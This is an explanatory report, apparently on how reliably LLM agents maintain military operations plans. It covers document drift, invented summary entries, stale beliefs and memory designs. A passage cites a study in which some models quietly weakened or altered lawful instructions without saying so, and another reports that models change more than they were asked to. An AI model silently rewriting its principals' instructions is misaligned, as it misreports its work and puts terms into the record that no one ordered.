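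Most invented tasks do not last long on their own. Only about a fifth of the unsourced decisions and open tasks reappeared in the next summary. But each summary contained about four such entries, most of them new, so correcting one summary does not keep new ones out of the next. An invented task can do lasting damage if the agent acts on it or copies it into the plan file before the next compaction.

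Models seem less likely to invent things when someone asks for a plain fact. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters and then asked it for 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and invented nothing. With only 20 questions, an invention rate of 10% could have gone unnoticed. The difference is still plausible, because a model can decline to give a missing figure, while a heading for open tasks prompts it to write something.

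An officer can catch an invented task by tracing each task in the summary back to an order, but to catch a missing prohibition, the officer has to go through the orders and look for each one in the summary.

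## How far does a plan degrade when a model rewrites it after every change?

A plan file survives compaction, so an agent can go back to it when a summary omits something. But each time the agent rewrites the file, it can introduce errors into entries that no order has changed. FRAGORD 3 in the river crossing only adds 30 vehicles, yet an agent that rewrites the whole plan in response must also reproduce the crossing time, the loan of 3rd Battalion and every other entry correctly.

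### Documents that should come back unchanged

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this kind of damage with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each field has several real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each document comes with 5 to 10 editing tasks, along with related files that the model does not need.

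Each task is paired with another that reverses it. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then a new session, with no memory of the first, merges the files back into one in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original accounts, so the researchers can score the result without writing a reference answer. A program extracts the contents of the original and the result and rates their similarity from 0 to 100. Each run chains ten of these round trips, 20 interactions in all, and each interaction starts from the model's own previous output.

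The 19 models lost half of their score on average, and the best three lost about a quarter. The last column of the table gives the score Claude Opus 4.6 would have had if it had lost the same share of its score in every round trip as in the first.

| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 83.6 |
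| 5 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 74.2 |
| 7 | 82.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 55.0 |

Most of the documents behind these averages degraded suddenly rather than steadily. The models often returned a document almost intact for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Failures of at least 10 points account for about 80% of the total loss. Half of Opus 4.6's runs had at least one such failure, and these failures made up 86% of its average loss of 26.9 points. That is about 0.86 × 26.9 ≈ 23 points per run, or roughly 47 points on average in the runs that had one. Smaller losses added up to less than 4 points per run. A staff whose agent behaved this way would usually have either a nearly intact plan or a badly damaged one, and several clean updates would not rule out a severe failure in the next.

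Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder to notice in a plan than deletions. An officer may miss a deleted paragraph, but has even less reason to check a complete table that contains one wrong fuel figure.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the score. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. In an analysis of GPT-5.2 alone, tasks that split, merged or classified material did more damage than local changes to text. Moving a crossing time is a local change, but dividing a plan among the three planning cells and later recombining their versions is more like the task with the charity's accounts.

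Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. A division's OPORD with its annexes is far longer than that. Removing the unneeded files raised the model's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In a separate experiment with 100 interactions, its score ended at 58.7 and was still declining. An agent that updated a plan every hour for four days would rewrite it 96 times.

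The percentages themselves do not apply to a headquarters. Laban and colleagues did not test planning, and their method requires exactly reversible edits. A FRAGORD usually changes much less of a document than these tasks do. The model in the experiment also could not see the original document after the first step, whereas a planning agent can reread its orders.

### Would a better agent avoid the damage?

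Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code. The models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter simonw objects that a tool for writing whole files still makes the model reproduce the whole document. Modern coding agents have tools that replace one passage and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

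The models could have made replacements by running code, but in about half of cases GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 edited only by writing out files, and the other two models did so in at least three quarters. Suppose a plan has 200 entries and a model miscopies 0.5% of the entries it writes. A full rewrite then introduces one error on average, while an edit that touches five entries introduces 0.025. However, a narrow edit that changes the number of vehicles leaves a fuel total of 36,000 litres in place unless the agent realises that the total depends on that number.

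Other tests confirm that the software around the model makes a large difference. In *DOCOPS*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 tasks with spreadsheets, Word files, slides and PDFs. GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of them through a fixed set of document functions, 52.4% with a command line, and 67.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, with written guidance on each file type. Even with good software, agents often made a local edit correctly but lost track of the document as a whole, and success fell almost to zero on the most complex spreadsheet tasks, where formulas refer to one another. Some agents broke the formulas. If an agent replaced the fuel formula in a synchronisation matrix with its current result, for example, the total would no longer update when more vehicles joined.

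Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, defends commercial products on similar grounds. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with simplified software and says production systems can reduce the damage through verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how much of a document such a system would preserve over 20 interactions.

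The models in the test are also no longer the best available. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with their successors, which will probably score higher, because OpenAI's models had already risen from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months. In *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of 642 editing cases in Microsoft Word, while three people averaged 82.8%. Its lead was wider on cases that combined several edits, at 84.4% to 69.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 66.7% overall. The checks covered surrounding content as well as the requested change. But each case began with a fresh document, and many concerned features such as charts and shapes, so the scores don't measure how much of a plan would remain intact after 20 rounds. They do give reason to doubt that a tired staff officer would edit more reliably.

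Newer models are not more faithful in every way. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. AlShikh did not test military orders, and the rates varied widely between kinds of work. An agent that treated a FRAGORD this way would put terms into the plan that no commander had ordered, and the next revision would start from them.

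Models can also change more than they were asked to, even when they don't disagree with anyone. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that models change more code than a repair requires, and that asking them to preserve the rest of the code generally reduces the excess. In a plan, an unrequested rewording might turn "be prepared to move" into "move".

### Why the losses slow down

Opus 4.6 lost 5.8% of its score in the first round trip but only about 1.7% in each of the last five. If it had kept losing 5.8% per round trip, it would have ended with 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 55% of the original instead of 73.1%.

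Much of the slowdown could come from averaging over easy and hard documents. Suppose that 70% of documents never suffer any damage and the other 30% lose 19.3% of what remains in every round trip. The average after one round is then

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.807 ≈ 0.942

and after ten rounds it is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.807¹⁰ ≈ 0.735

Both figures are very close to those for Opus 4.6, even though each document's loss rate in this example never changes. Real documents would not fall so neatly into two groups, but the large failures also suggest a mixture of documents with different loss rates. In the first round trip, 13.7% of the Opus 4.6 runs had a failure of at least 10 points. By the end, 49.7% had had one, compared with the 1 − 0.863¹⁰ ≈ 77% expected if every run had faced the first-round risk in all ten rounds. This is presumably because the documents that got through the early rounds without one were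 less prone to such failures from the start.

Damage to a single document may also slow over successive rewrites, because the most fragile details change first. For example, a summary can drop "probably" from "probably destroyed" only once.

The experiment's design may also contribute to the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so later rounds repeated earlier ones, and a document that has survived a task once is more likely to survive it again. Orders in an operation rarely repeat this way. Repair is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown, because a model that sees only the current version cannot recover a number lost in an earlier session.

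So a staff that measured losses over one day and projected them forward at the same rate would be too pessimistic about the average plan, though it could still be right about its own plan. In the example, a document from the fragile group has only about 12% of its content left after ten rounds, and its losses slow only because there is less content left to lose.

### When errors and repairs balance

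An agent that can go back to its orders may correct some of its earlier mistakes, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Divide the plan into items such as times, unit assignments and restrictions. In each revision cycle, a correct item goes wrong with probability p, whether because the agent miscopies it or because it misses a change. A wrong item becomes right again with probability c. If wₙ is the share of items that are wrong after n cycles, then

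wₙ₊₁ = wₙ(1 − c) + (1 − wₙ)p

The first term is the old errors that survive and the second is the new ones. If the plan starts out correct, the share after n cycles is

wₙ = p/(p + c) × (1 − (1 − p − c)ⁿ)

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the share of wrong items approaches p/(p + c). At that share, the agent corrects as many items per cycle as it makes wrong.

The following numbers use invented inputs: 200 items, an error rate of 0.5% per cycle, and a repair rate of either zero or 5%.

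| Revision cycles | Wrong items without repair | Wrong items with 5% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 12 |
| 96 | 76 | 18 |
| Without limit | 200 | 18 |

Repair makes a moderate difference over 20 cycles, which a short trial could easily miss. After 96 cycles, a plan has 18 wrong items with repair and 76 without it. The long-run number of wrong items depends only on the ratio of the error rate to the repair rate, so halving the error rate eventually has the same effect as doubling the repair rate. Either change would reduce the 18 to between 9 and 10.

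Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, reach the same kind of limit for agents that keep adding notes to their own memory. Each step removes a fraction γ of the existing error and adds a new amount ν. If both stay constant, the mean error settles at ν/γ. Setting ν = p and γ = p + c gives the formula above. γ includes p because an item that is already wrong cannot go wrong again.

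Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can achieve by checking its own text. Two situations can produce exactly the same messages even though a bridge stands in one and has just collapsed in the other. A reviewer who sees only the messages must make the same decision in both, so no rule for accepting or rejecting changes to the record can reliably improve it in both situations. A check that uses outside information, such as a report from an engineer at the bridge, can do so. Reviewing the text is still useful when the text settles the question. For example, an agent can correct its account of what the commander ordered by comparing its plan with the orders on file, but it may learn nothing about the bridge from them.

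The practical gain in their experiment was small. A system that combined this kind of outside check with their other methods solved 361 of 500 software problems, compared with 354 for a public reference system.

The two-rate model does not account for how serious errors are or how they cluster, and both matter in a headquarters. It counts a wrong spare-parts figure and a missing no-fire area as one error each, and it gives only the average number of errors. If damage comes in rare, large failures, as it did in DELEGATE-52, an average of 12 wrong items could mean that half the plans have two and the other half have 22.

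### Does one mistake lead to another?

The calculation also treats p as constant, however many errors the record already contains. That would be too optimistic if past errors made a language model more likely to produce new ones, which might happen because language models continue the text they are given.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by varying how many errors a model saw in its own earlier answers to a long series of simple steps. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Most leading models now reason first, so direct imitation of their own earlier errors may be less of a problem than it was for older models.

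Even weak imitation would add many wrong items over a long run of cycles. Suppose that p starts at 0.5%, as before, but rises by one percentage point for every 10% of items that are wrong, and that the repair rate stays at 5%. The plan then has about 29 wrong items instead of 12 after 20 cycles, and more than 100 instead of 18 after 96. Early errors do the most harm in this version because they raise the error rate in every later cycle.

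More recently, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-Web2Code*, damaged 102 web pages step by step, then had 13 coding agents undo the damage one step at a time. Each agent started every step from its own previous result, so it inherited its own errors. The researchers told the agents to change nothing outside the marked areas, and scored those areas separately from the rest of the page. Early errors persisted, and later edits made them worse.

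Errors can spread without imitation. If an agent rebuilds the top of a page at the wrong height, everything below it moves, and the agent's later repairs start from the wrong layout. Similarly, a wrong crossing time in a plan affects every timetable built on it.

Starting a new session to stop the errors would remove the agent's earlier answers from view, and with them much of what it could imitate, but the wrong crossing time would remain in the plan file. DELEGATE-52 used a new session for every step, and its documents still degraded.

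### Long runs of a simulated business

Running a business over many simulated days is more like maintaining a plan than editing a recipe is, because stock runs down, deliveries are late and the agent has to act on its own records. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a vending machine by placing orders, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models made money in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered.

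The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so lost history was probably not the main cause. Much as in DELEGATE-52, the models worked competently for long stretches, with occasional severe failures. The models date from early 2025, so their failure rate is a poor guide to that of current models. Their inability to recover is the more relevant finding for a headquarters. In the two-rate model, it corresponds to a repair rate near zero when the record contains the most errors.

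### Can an agent that handles 27-hour tasks keep a plan?

Results on long software tasks are far more encouraging. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Such tasks require a model to build on its own earlier work for a long time, so a model that corrupted everything it edited could not finish them.

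A headquarters would need a success rate well above 50%. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a 50% chance of completing 27 hours would imply a 90% chance of completing 27 × ln 0.9 / ln 0.5 ≈ 4.1 hours and a 99% chance of completing about 23 minutes. These conversions are rough, because the DELEGATE-52 scores give reason to doubt that the risk is constant. The times are also for human work, and an agent may need much less time to do the same work. Nobody has measured how many hours of skilled work it takes to maintain a division's plan for a day.

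The larger difference is in what the agent can check as it works. A coding agent can run its program, see that something has failed and fix it, which in the two-rate model means a high repair rate. This may be why Python held up so well in DELEGATE-52, although models also train heavily on code. The correct answer in a coding task normally stays the same throughout, but in an operation it changes with each order, so the checks have to change too. Once FRAGORD 5 arrives, a program that checks that the brigade crosses at 0600 on day 3 will reject the correct plan until someone updates the program.

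Agents on software tasks also tend to be graded only on the finished product, so an agent can break a program, repair it later and still receive full marks. Military units act on a plan while the agent is still revising it, so a correction may come after they have acted on the error.

An agent could check some parts of a plan after every change. Fuel must equal the number of vehicles times the consumption of each, two neighbouring brigades must show the same boundary between them, and a battalion cannot be on loan and in reserve at the same hour. The results on software suggest that a strong model given such checks would repair many of its own errors. But the checks would not show whether the road on the far bank will carry tanks, or whether a rewritten task still expresses the commander's intent.

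Automatic checks can also pass work that a careful reader would reject. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a fuller review of code that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for real software projects. The agent passed the automatic scoring on 38% of the tasks. The reviewers also looked for missing documentation, thin testing and code that would be hard to maintain, and METR concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do. The model is old, but the gap between automatic scoring and fuller review does not depend on its age. A plan with consistent fuel totals, matching boundaries and no battalion in two places would pass every check in the last paragraph even if it had lost the restriction around the hospital.

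## How does an agent miss a change that no order announces?

An agent can apply every FRAGORD correctly and still have an inaccurate picture of conditions on the ground, because bridges collapse, roads flood and battalions take wrong turns without any headquarters issuing an order. The agent learns of such changes only from reports, which may be late or incomplete, or may never arrive.

Suppose a company reports from a farm at 1000 and from a village at 1200, but a weak radio link delays the first report until 1215. An agent that treats the last report to arrive as the current one will wrongly record the company as back at the farm. It has to sort reports by observation time, so each entry needs that time as well as the arrival time. The report from the village may also be incomplete, for instance if one platoon stayed behind with a broken-down vehicle. A missing report is harder still to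 interpret, because silence can mean that nothing has changed or that a radio has failed.

### How confidence in a report falls with age

The standard mathematical tool for this problem is the belief state, which *Beyond Memory* writes as

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s_t is the actual situation at time t, s is one possible situation, and h_t is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The belief state gives each possible situation a probability given h_t, and the probabilities add up to 1. If no message arrives all afternoon, the text in the agent's files stays the same, but the probabilities should keep changing because units may have moved.

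For example, suppose a company reports at 0800 that it is at a crossroads, and that in any hour there is a 20% chance that it leaves. The chance that it is still there is 80% after one hour and 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% after six. Call this chance q. If the company would report a move, then hearing nothing is a reason to think it has stayed, and how good a reason depends on the radio. Let r be the chance that a report of a move gets through. There are two ways to hear nothing: the company stayed, or it moved and the report was lost. So

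P(still there, given silence) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r))

The table gives the result for three states of the radio link.

| Hours since the report | 9 in 10 reports get through | Half get through | None get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| 3 | 91% | 68% | 51% |
| 6 | 78% | 42% | 26% |

All three columns describe the same message log, with one report at 0800 and nothing since. To know which column applies, the agent needs information about the radio link. It would help to require units to report every hour even if nothing has changed. A missed report would then suggest a broken link, and each report that arrived would restart the count of hours since the last one. The 20% is invented, and one rate would not suit every unit, because a reconnaissance patrol moves far more often than a field hospital.

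An agent that stores only "company at the crossroads" treats that position as being as certain at 1400 as it was at 0800. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent memory works this way and that the resulting errors reinforce themselves. In the paper's example, an agent gets no response from an online service several times, records that the service has failed and stops using it, so it never finds out when the service is working again. Similarly, an agent that has recorded a ford as impassable after rain will route every convoy elsewhere, so no driver will be there to report that the water has gone down.

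Storing probabilities is one possible remedy, but they do not automatically fall as reports age. In the design Liao and colleagues propose, an entry ranks lower in searches as it ages but keeps its original probability.

### The shootdown of two Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead F-15 pilot had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks friendly aircraft and identifies unknown ones, was supporting both flights.

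*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes how the AWACS crew lost track of the Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots reported leaving the town of Zakhu, and a controller resumed tracking them. When the helicopters entered the mountains, their signals faded and the symbol that identified them disappeared from the display. The officer in charge of the controllers later testified that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. The crew also did not want to send commanders on the ground a position that nobody could confirm, so dropping the symbol seemed most accurate.

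The crew no longer knew the position of the helicopters, but the helicopters were very likely still in the no-fly zone, and without the symbol the display did not show this. An agent makes the same mistake if it deletes an entry that has become uncertain instead of marking it as uncertain.

Other evidence could have corrected the picture. The Black Hawk crews had given their destination as a code word, but the controller did not know which town it stood for and did not look it up. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative agency of the U.S. Congress, reports that the AWACS began receiving the helicopters' identification signals again about seven minutes before the shootdown, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, and nobody on the AWACS told them that friendly helicopters were in the area.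 According to a chronology in Stars and Stripes (1994), the pilots' briefing that morning had covered Iraqi aircraft, missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but not the Black Hawks.

The evidence does not establish that the helicopters had the wrong identification code set because of a missed order. Military aircraft identify one another by sending an electronic query and reading the coded reply. For one type of query, called Mode I, the operation used one code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it. The Black Hawks were inside the zone with the outside code set. Leveson and colleagues write that the crews did not know there were separate codes. Nobody aboard survived to confirm this, but other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code in the zone and that no one had told them it was wrong. They could easily have taken the lack of correction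 to mean that they were using the right code.

Neither account gives the date when the second code came into use, so the case does not show that the crews missed a recent change. They may never have learned the rule.

It is also doubtful that the wrong code contributed to the shootdown. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the code had prevented the F-15s from receiving a Mode I reply. GAO found this conclusion mistaken, because the pilots said they had made several attempts with settings that should have displayed a reply whatever the code. An Air Force analysis could not establish why no reply was displayed.

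The case shows that a headquarters can have the evidence it needs without anyone putting it together. It cannot show how often a software agent would fail, because it involved none and an Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. An agent on the AWACS could have quickly looked up the code word and compared each unknown contact with the helicopters' last report. But if it had followed the crew's practice of dropping the symbol when the signal faded, it might have failed in the same way. Even a correct record would have helped only if a warning had reached the pilots in time, and the lead pilot's visual check lasted three to four seconds.

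### Evidence that contradicts an old belief without mentioning it

The returning signals on the AWACS were evidence about the helicopters themselves, but an agent often has to notice that a report about one thing undermines an entry about another. After a report that shelling has hit a battalion's fuel trucks, an entry that says the battalion can move at dusk may no longer be true, even though the report does not mention the move.

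*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 400 scenarios from everyday life. In each one, a user says something that supports a belief, then later makes a remark that invalidates the belief without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. Unrelated conversations surround the two remarks, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

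The scenarios are of two types. In a *direct change*, both remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a *knock-on change*, the model has to carry the change over from one thing to another, as from the leg to the commute. Chao and colleagues then put three kinds of question to the model:

- A *direct question* asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
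- A question with an *outdated premise* takes the old belief for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A *planning request* mentions neither remark but depends on the change, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

A judge model passed an answer only if the answer showed awareness of the change. In a separate check, its verdicts matched people's 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, with direct changes before the slash and knock-on changes after it.

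| Model | Direct question | Outdated premise | Planning request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
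| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |

Knock-on changes were harder than direct ones for nearly every model. Models also did not always use a change they had recognised. Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the questions that asked outright about direct changes, but only 39% of the planning requests. Doing well on other tasks is a poor guide to these scores. GPT-5.4 was one of the three best models at preserving documents in DELEGATE-52, but here it scored below Google's small Flash-Lite model.

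Agents that searched a separate memory often found the new evidence but still failed. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory tool, running it with GPT-4o-mini. For planning requests, its search returned the new remark 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases still failed. The problem began when the tool stored the new remark. It retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both entries then stayed in memory, with nothing to show that the new one had invalidated the old one.

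These scores would not carry over directly to a headquarters. Language models wrote the scenarios, and each contains only one change, whereas reports in an operation can overturn several entries at once. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable, although human experts reviewed every scenario. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, though the user could have been on holiday. An officer would want the agent to flag such a conflict and ask about it rather than change the record based on a guess.

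Nobody appears to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but size alone does not ensure it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a follow-up on how reliance on stale memory varies with model size, cites earlier evidence that larger models can be more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

### When the question itself is out of date

The models did worst on questions with an outdated premise, and staff officers are likely to ask many such questions. An officer who comes back on shift at 0600 remembers the situation as it was at midnight. The officer might ask, "Since 3rd Battalion is at the quarry, which road should it take to the crossing?" During the night, however, the battalion reported that it was refuelling in a town ten kilometres away, without mentioning the quarry. An agent that accepts the premise will plan a route from the wrong place.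 The officer may then take the answer as confirmation that the battalion is at the quarry, because the agent has read every report and raised no objection.

An officer who asks the agent "Where is 3rd Battalion, and when did it last report?" before requesting a route would reduce the risk. When the change was direct, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92% of direct questions but only 30% of questions with an outdated premise, so it often failed to use a change that it could recognise when asked. But officers are most likely to ask such a question when they already suspect a change, so those who most need the correction have no reason to ask.

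The scores may exaggerate the harm. A bicycle maintenance plan can be sound without mentioning that its owner's leg is healing, but it would presumably fail the test. The weakness also seems correctable. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides, as each new remark arrives, which older entries still hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on outdated premises from zero to 78% after direct changes and to 75% after knock-on changes.

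### Plans that nobody reads until they are needed

Branches and sequels can go out of date without anyone noticing, because planners write them early and the staff may not open them again until an event calls for them. Units tend to find errors in the current plan as they carry it out. A battalion ordered over a collapsed bridge, for example, will report the problem. Units aren't driving the routes in a branch, so they don't report errors in it.

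A branch also depends on several assumptions at once. The brigade's branch for the loss of a bridge might assume that 3rd Battalion can reach the crossing within an hour, that the road on the far bank will carry tanks, that the artillery has enough ammunition to cover the move, and three other things. Suppose each of the six assumptions has a 95% chance of surviving any given day. After three days, each one is still 0.95³ ≈ 86% likely to hold, but the chance that all six do is only

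0.95^(6 × 3) ≈ 40%

This treats the assumptions as independent. If they tend to fail together, as they might in heavy rain, the chance that all six hold is higher. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly real branches go out of date.

A sequel also depends on the expected result of an operation still under way. Suppose the brigade's sequel is an attack on the afternoon of day 3, a few hours after the crossing, supported by aircraft that the staff requested days earlier. FRAGORD 5 then moves the crossing to day 4 without mentioning the sequel. Unless someone changes the request, the aircraft will arrive a day early.

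Even a plan in daily use can stay out of date for years. Leveson and colleagues found that when the mission in northern Iraq changed in September 1991, the task force changed its organisation but not its operations plan. It abolished the post responsible for coordination between the Army helicopters' headquarters and the air component, and set up no other channel. The shootdown came 31 months later. People were flying missions under the plan throughout that time. A branch or sequel that nobody is using would presumably be easier to overlook.

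A plan with ten branches of six assumptions each has 60 assumptions to check. At Fort Polk's rate of 104 reports an hour, checking every report against every assumption would take 6,240 comparisons an hour, which is feasible for software but not for people. The STALE results suggest that an agent would still miss many of the conflicts, because a report rarely mentions the assumption it undermines. Even when asked directly whether an old belief still held after a knock-on change, the best model was wrong 31% of the time.

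Some assumptions also have to be checked on the ground, and there are never enough patrols or drones to check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies a similar problem in agents that inherit constraints from earlier work and have a limited budget for verifying them. It would make sense for a headquarters to start with the assumptions behind the branch that the commander is most likely to need next. If the staff waits until a bridge is unusable, it may have only minutes to find out whether the road on the far bank can support tanks.

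## Which ways of keeping the record reduce drift, and by how much?

Designers have tried several ways to keep an agent's record from drifting, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on a military plan. The table lists the main results. The tests differ too much for readers to rank the designs by their gains.

| Design | Designers | Test and model | Compared with | Score without | Score with | Designers built the test? |
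|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMem | Fan and colleagues | StateMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best other method | 20.5% | 36.3% | Yes |
| Source filter | Min and Chen | AppWorld tasks solved in all three runs, GPT-5.6 Luna | Unfiltered summaries | 64.3% | 73.2% | No |
| BeliefMem | Liao and colleagues | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Next-80B | Best other memory | 54.0% | 58.7% | No |
| Progression of States | *Beyond Memory* | ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | Best other method | 72.4% | 88.8% | No |
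| CUPMEM | Chao and colleagues | STALE, GPT-4o-mini | The model alone | 8.7% | 68.0% | Yes |

AppWorld tests agents on requests in simulated phone apps, and ALFWorld tests them on household tasks described in text. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. CUPMEM produced the largest gain, with a small model released in 2024.

### Marking lapsed entries and linking dependent ones

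StateMem turns a conversation into a list of entries and keeps track of which ones still hold. It works in three steps:

1. After each message, a model writes any new facts, rules or decisions as separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a priority, a source and links to the entries it depends on. The model also names older entries that the message replaces.
2. A program marks those older entries as superseded. It then follows the links and flags the entries that depend on them for a recheck, which needs no further model calls.
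3. When a question arrives, the program hides the superseded entries and lists the rest, with the reason for each flag. A model recalculates what it needs and answers.

In the river crossing, 0400 would be marked as superseded once FRAGORD 1 arrived, so the old time would no longer appear when the agent answers a question. When FRAGORD 3 adds vehicles, the 36,000 litres of fuel would be flagged for recalculation, provided the agent had linked the fuel figure to the number of vehicles when it read the OPORD.

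Marking superseded entries produced most of the gain, raising the share of questions DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly from 17.4% with entries alone to 29.8%. The full system scored 36.3%, which fell to 30.1% without the instruction to recalculate.

Removing the dependency links raised the score to 37.3%, a difference of three answers out of 322. The links helped a little in short scenarios but flagged too much in long ones, where they lowered the score by 12.5 points on questions whose old answer still held. FRAGORD 5 could cause the same excess flagging, because much of the plan depends on the crossing time. If the agent had linked the hospital restriction to the crossing, the delay would flag the restriction, and the model might drop it.

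Even with StateMem, accuracy remained low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the stale answer to 49.1% of the questions, more often than it gave the right one. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, about the same as an existing retrieval method at 22.4%. Fan and colleagues call their margins an upper bound because StateMem follows the same rules they used to build the traps. On LongMemEval, which other researchers wrote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% when given the whole conversation. StateMem did help with LongMemEval's questions about time, raising the score from 39.1% to 62.4%.

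StateMem also needs a model call for every message. At the rate reports came in at Fort Polk, that would be about 2,500 calls a day, not counting any calls to answer questions.

Links may work better when the system checks whether an entry has other support before revising it, as in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026). Removing that check lowered the system's F1 score for finding affected entries by 11.3 points. F1 penalises both missed entries and false alarms. For entries three or more links away from the change, the system scored 75.1, but only 17.9 when it did not pass changes along the chain. A model that reread the full history without stored links scored 25.7. Losing a bridge sets off a chain of this length, because it changes how long the crossing takes, then when it ends, then the air defence cover.

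*PACMI* (2026) also passes changes along links. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best rival made 29. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise.

### The same rules at the moment of answering

Fan and colleagues also tried the idea without stored entries. Their wrapper is an instruction added to the call that answers the question. The model first writes out how each relevant value has changed, in at most 250 words, and then applies four rules:

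- A later value replaces an earlier one.
- A standing rule outranks a single instance.
- The model recalculates derived values instead of quoting them.
- A fact lapses only when something explicitly replaces it or when it expires.

Under the last rule, a liaison officer's remark about patients leaving the hospital would not lift the restriction, and the loan of 3rd Battalion would end at noon on day 3 even if no one sent a message.

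Fan and colleagues tested the wrapper on 60 StateMemBench scenarios with six memory and retrieval tools and two models. It raised scores by 32 to 67 points, to between 57% and 75%. Some of that gain came from giving the model more text and asking it to take notes. The wrapper's structure, meaning its value histories and rules, added 15 to 32 points over a control with the same length and context. On LongMemEval, the structure still helped Qwen, but changed DeepSeek's results by only −5 to +5 points.

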